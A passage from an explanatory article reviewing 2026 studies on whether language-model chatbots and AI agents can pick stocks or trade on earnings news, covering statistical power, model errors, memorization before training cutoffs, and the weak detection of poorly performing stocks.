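Ten months is also a very short test period. With so few observations, a t-statistic has to exceed 2.26 to pass the usual 5% threshold, and only the Gemini and Perplexity results with the formula do, with or without corrections. None of the twelve results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. A typical structured portfolio's monthly results varied by around 4 percentage points, so a ten-month test could reliably detect only an edge of at least about 3.5% a month. Even an excellent edge of 1% a month would take more than ten years to detect.

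The paper's list of errors is more informative than the returns it reports. One chatbot used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, to judge the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus IT Group. Others treated a low share price relative to earnings as a bad sign when the formula counted it as good, or gave every bank the same default score of 0.85. Any of these mistakes could create a wide gap between the chatbot's rating and an expert's, and the chatbot could still give a fluent explanation for it. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk found fewer such errors, but still some, in the versions available by January 2026. When a gap is striking, it therefore makes sense to check first that the model judged the right company.

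### Understanding news that is already in the price

Koijen and Levy's *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (2026) shows that language models can identify what moves share prices and still be too late to profit from it. Their systems use a company's earnings announcement to estimate how its share price reacts over about a day. According to UChicago News' *How AI is starting to explain stock-price moves*, the test used three leading models and nearly 2,000 announcements from late 2025. The models worked in real time, so they couldn't have memorized the reactions.

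The traditional explanation for these reactions is the earnings surprise, the difference between reported earnings and analysts' forecasts. Together with other standard measures, it explains about 8% of the variation in returns. The best AI systems raised this to nearly 20%. The comparison resembles the incremental regression, and the models' reading added a lot to a measure based on expert forecasts. But the outcome is the return at the time of the announcement, and most of that return has already happened by the time a trader has read the model's answer.

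Koijen and Levy also used software to improve the models' instructions based on past errors. One of the resulting rules, shown in their slides, is to assume that good news is already in the price. Record profits and 20% growth count as neutral, and only something shocking, such as a company doubling its own forecast, justifies predicting a large rise. The model's initial predictions were based on how good the results were, but the price depended on how much better they were than investors had expected. Someone who treats a gap between a model and an expert rating as a forecast of returns could make the same mistake.

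Dehkordi and Parvini (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, measured how quickly the chance to profit from a language model's reading of the news disappears. They fixed their analysis plan in advance, published its hash, and opened the test data only once. Three commercial models read news about S&P 500 companies with the names hidden. The models' readings correlated at 0.074 to 0.077 with the share-price move between the news and the next morning's opening, but had no relation to the move after that. The models had understood the news, but share prices already reflected it by the time anyone could trade at the opening price.

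This is hard to reconcile with Chen and Pu's profits, which also start at the opening. One reason may be that their portfolio held only 20 stocks and kept each one until the next morning, so it also gained from news released during the following day and night. The early headline results are easier to reconcile because they were strongest for small companies, which the S&P 500 excludes.

Even if prices absorb news within hours, a trader could try to act before the news arrives. Wang (2026) tested this in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* with 598 earnings announcements by large American companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. AI agents based on five models from four developers studied recent news, rivals' results, short selling and share sales by executives, then decided whether to buy or short each stock before the announcement. No agent reliably did better than buying every stock before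 its announcement, which earned an average of 0.18% per announcement after costs, almost all of it in 2020.

A Gemini-based agent had the largest apparent success. It earned 0.33% per announcement before its training cutoff when it could see the company's name, but lost 0.26% after the cutoff. On events from July 2026 onward, when none of the models could have known the results, no agent made money reliably. The iPulse AI forecasts that Ramdowar tested, also from 2026, showed no overall skill either. These tests used newer models than most of the research on ratings, so outdated AI can't fully explain the poor results.

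The evidence is more encouraging for longer-term forecasts. *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule* (Lehner and Lopez-Lira, 2026) used language models whose training data ended on known dates. The information these models had extracted from public writing was associated with companies' later performance and share returns, even after accounting for standard valuation measures. This is closer than the news tests to asking a model for its overall assessment of a company. Prices may absorb a single headline quickly but take longer to reflect what thousands of scattered documents imply. The evidence covers few separate market episodes, however, because only a handful of model versions exist and the periods after their cutoffs overlap.

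### The bottom of the ranking

Even if the gains from Chen and Pu's top 20 are entirely real, they don't support the claim that the raters missed something bad, because that claim is about the stocks the model ranks lowest.

Chen and Pu found that the 20 lowest-rated stocks did not do significantly worse than the market after adjusting for risk. They suggest that bad companies are harder for a chatbot to recognize than good ones because managers disguise bad news and social media adds noise. The chatbot may also have given low ratings to companies whose problems were already public. Its lowest-rated stocks tended to have fallen recently, so investors had probably reacted to the same news.

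Their conclusion that the chatbot couldn't identify losers is a little too strong. On the daily ratings, the bottom 20 stocks had an abnormal return of −0.129% a day (t = −1.02). The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38% to +0.12%, so the chatbot might have been as good at finding losers as at finding winners. The weekly and monthly ratings give less support for that possibility. The bottom 20 returned 0.035% a day more than expected on the weekly ratings and 0.039% less on the monthly ones, both close to zero.

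Other studies also found little skill at predicting bad outcomes. Trading on the AI analyst's more pessimistic forecasts didn't earn significant profits. Wang gave agents 409 cases in which a stock had fallen by at least 3% on bad news and asked whether to buy it. Good choices could have helped, since 31% of the stocks fell another 10% at some point in the next 20 trading days, while 47% recovered at least half of the original loss. A Gemini-based agent judged almost every fall to be an overreaction and bought 96% of the stocks. No agent's choices did better than buying all of them. The early headline study is evidence against this pattern, because its predictions were strongest after negative news, but it concerned reactions to news that was already public.

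However, average returns are a poor way to look for hidden scandals. Suppose a company the model distrusts has a 5% chance each year of a scandal that cuts its share price by 40%, compared with 2% for other companies with the same analyst recommendation. If investors haven't noticed the extra risk, it lowers the average return by 3% × 40% = 1.2% a year, or about 0.005% a day. The standard error for Chen and Pu's bottom 20 was 0.126% a day, around 26 times as large, so their test could not have detected even a warning this useful.

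Counting the scandals would require far less data than comparing average returns. If individual shares' yearly returns typically vary by 40 percentage points, a comparison of average returns would need about 17,400 company-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A comparison of how many companies had such a scandal would need about 600. As with fraud, the researcher should still control for recent returns and short interest.
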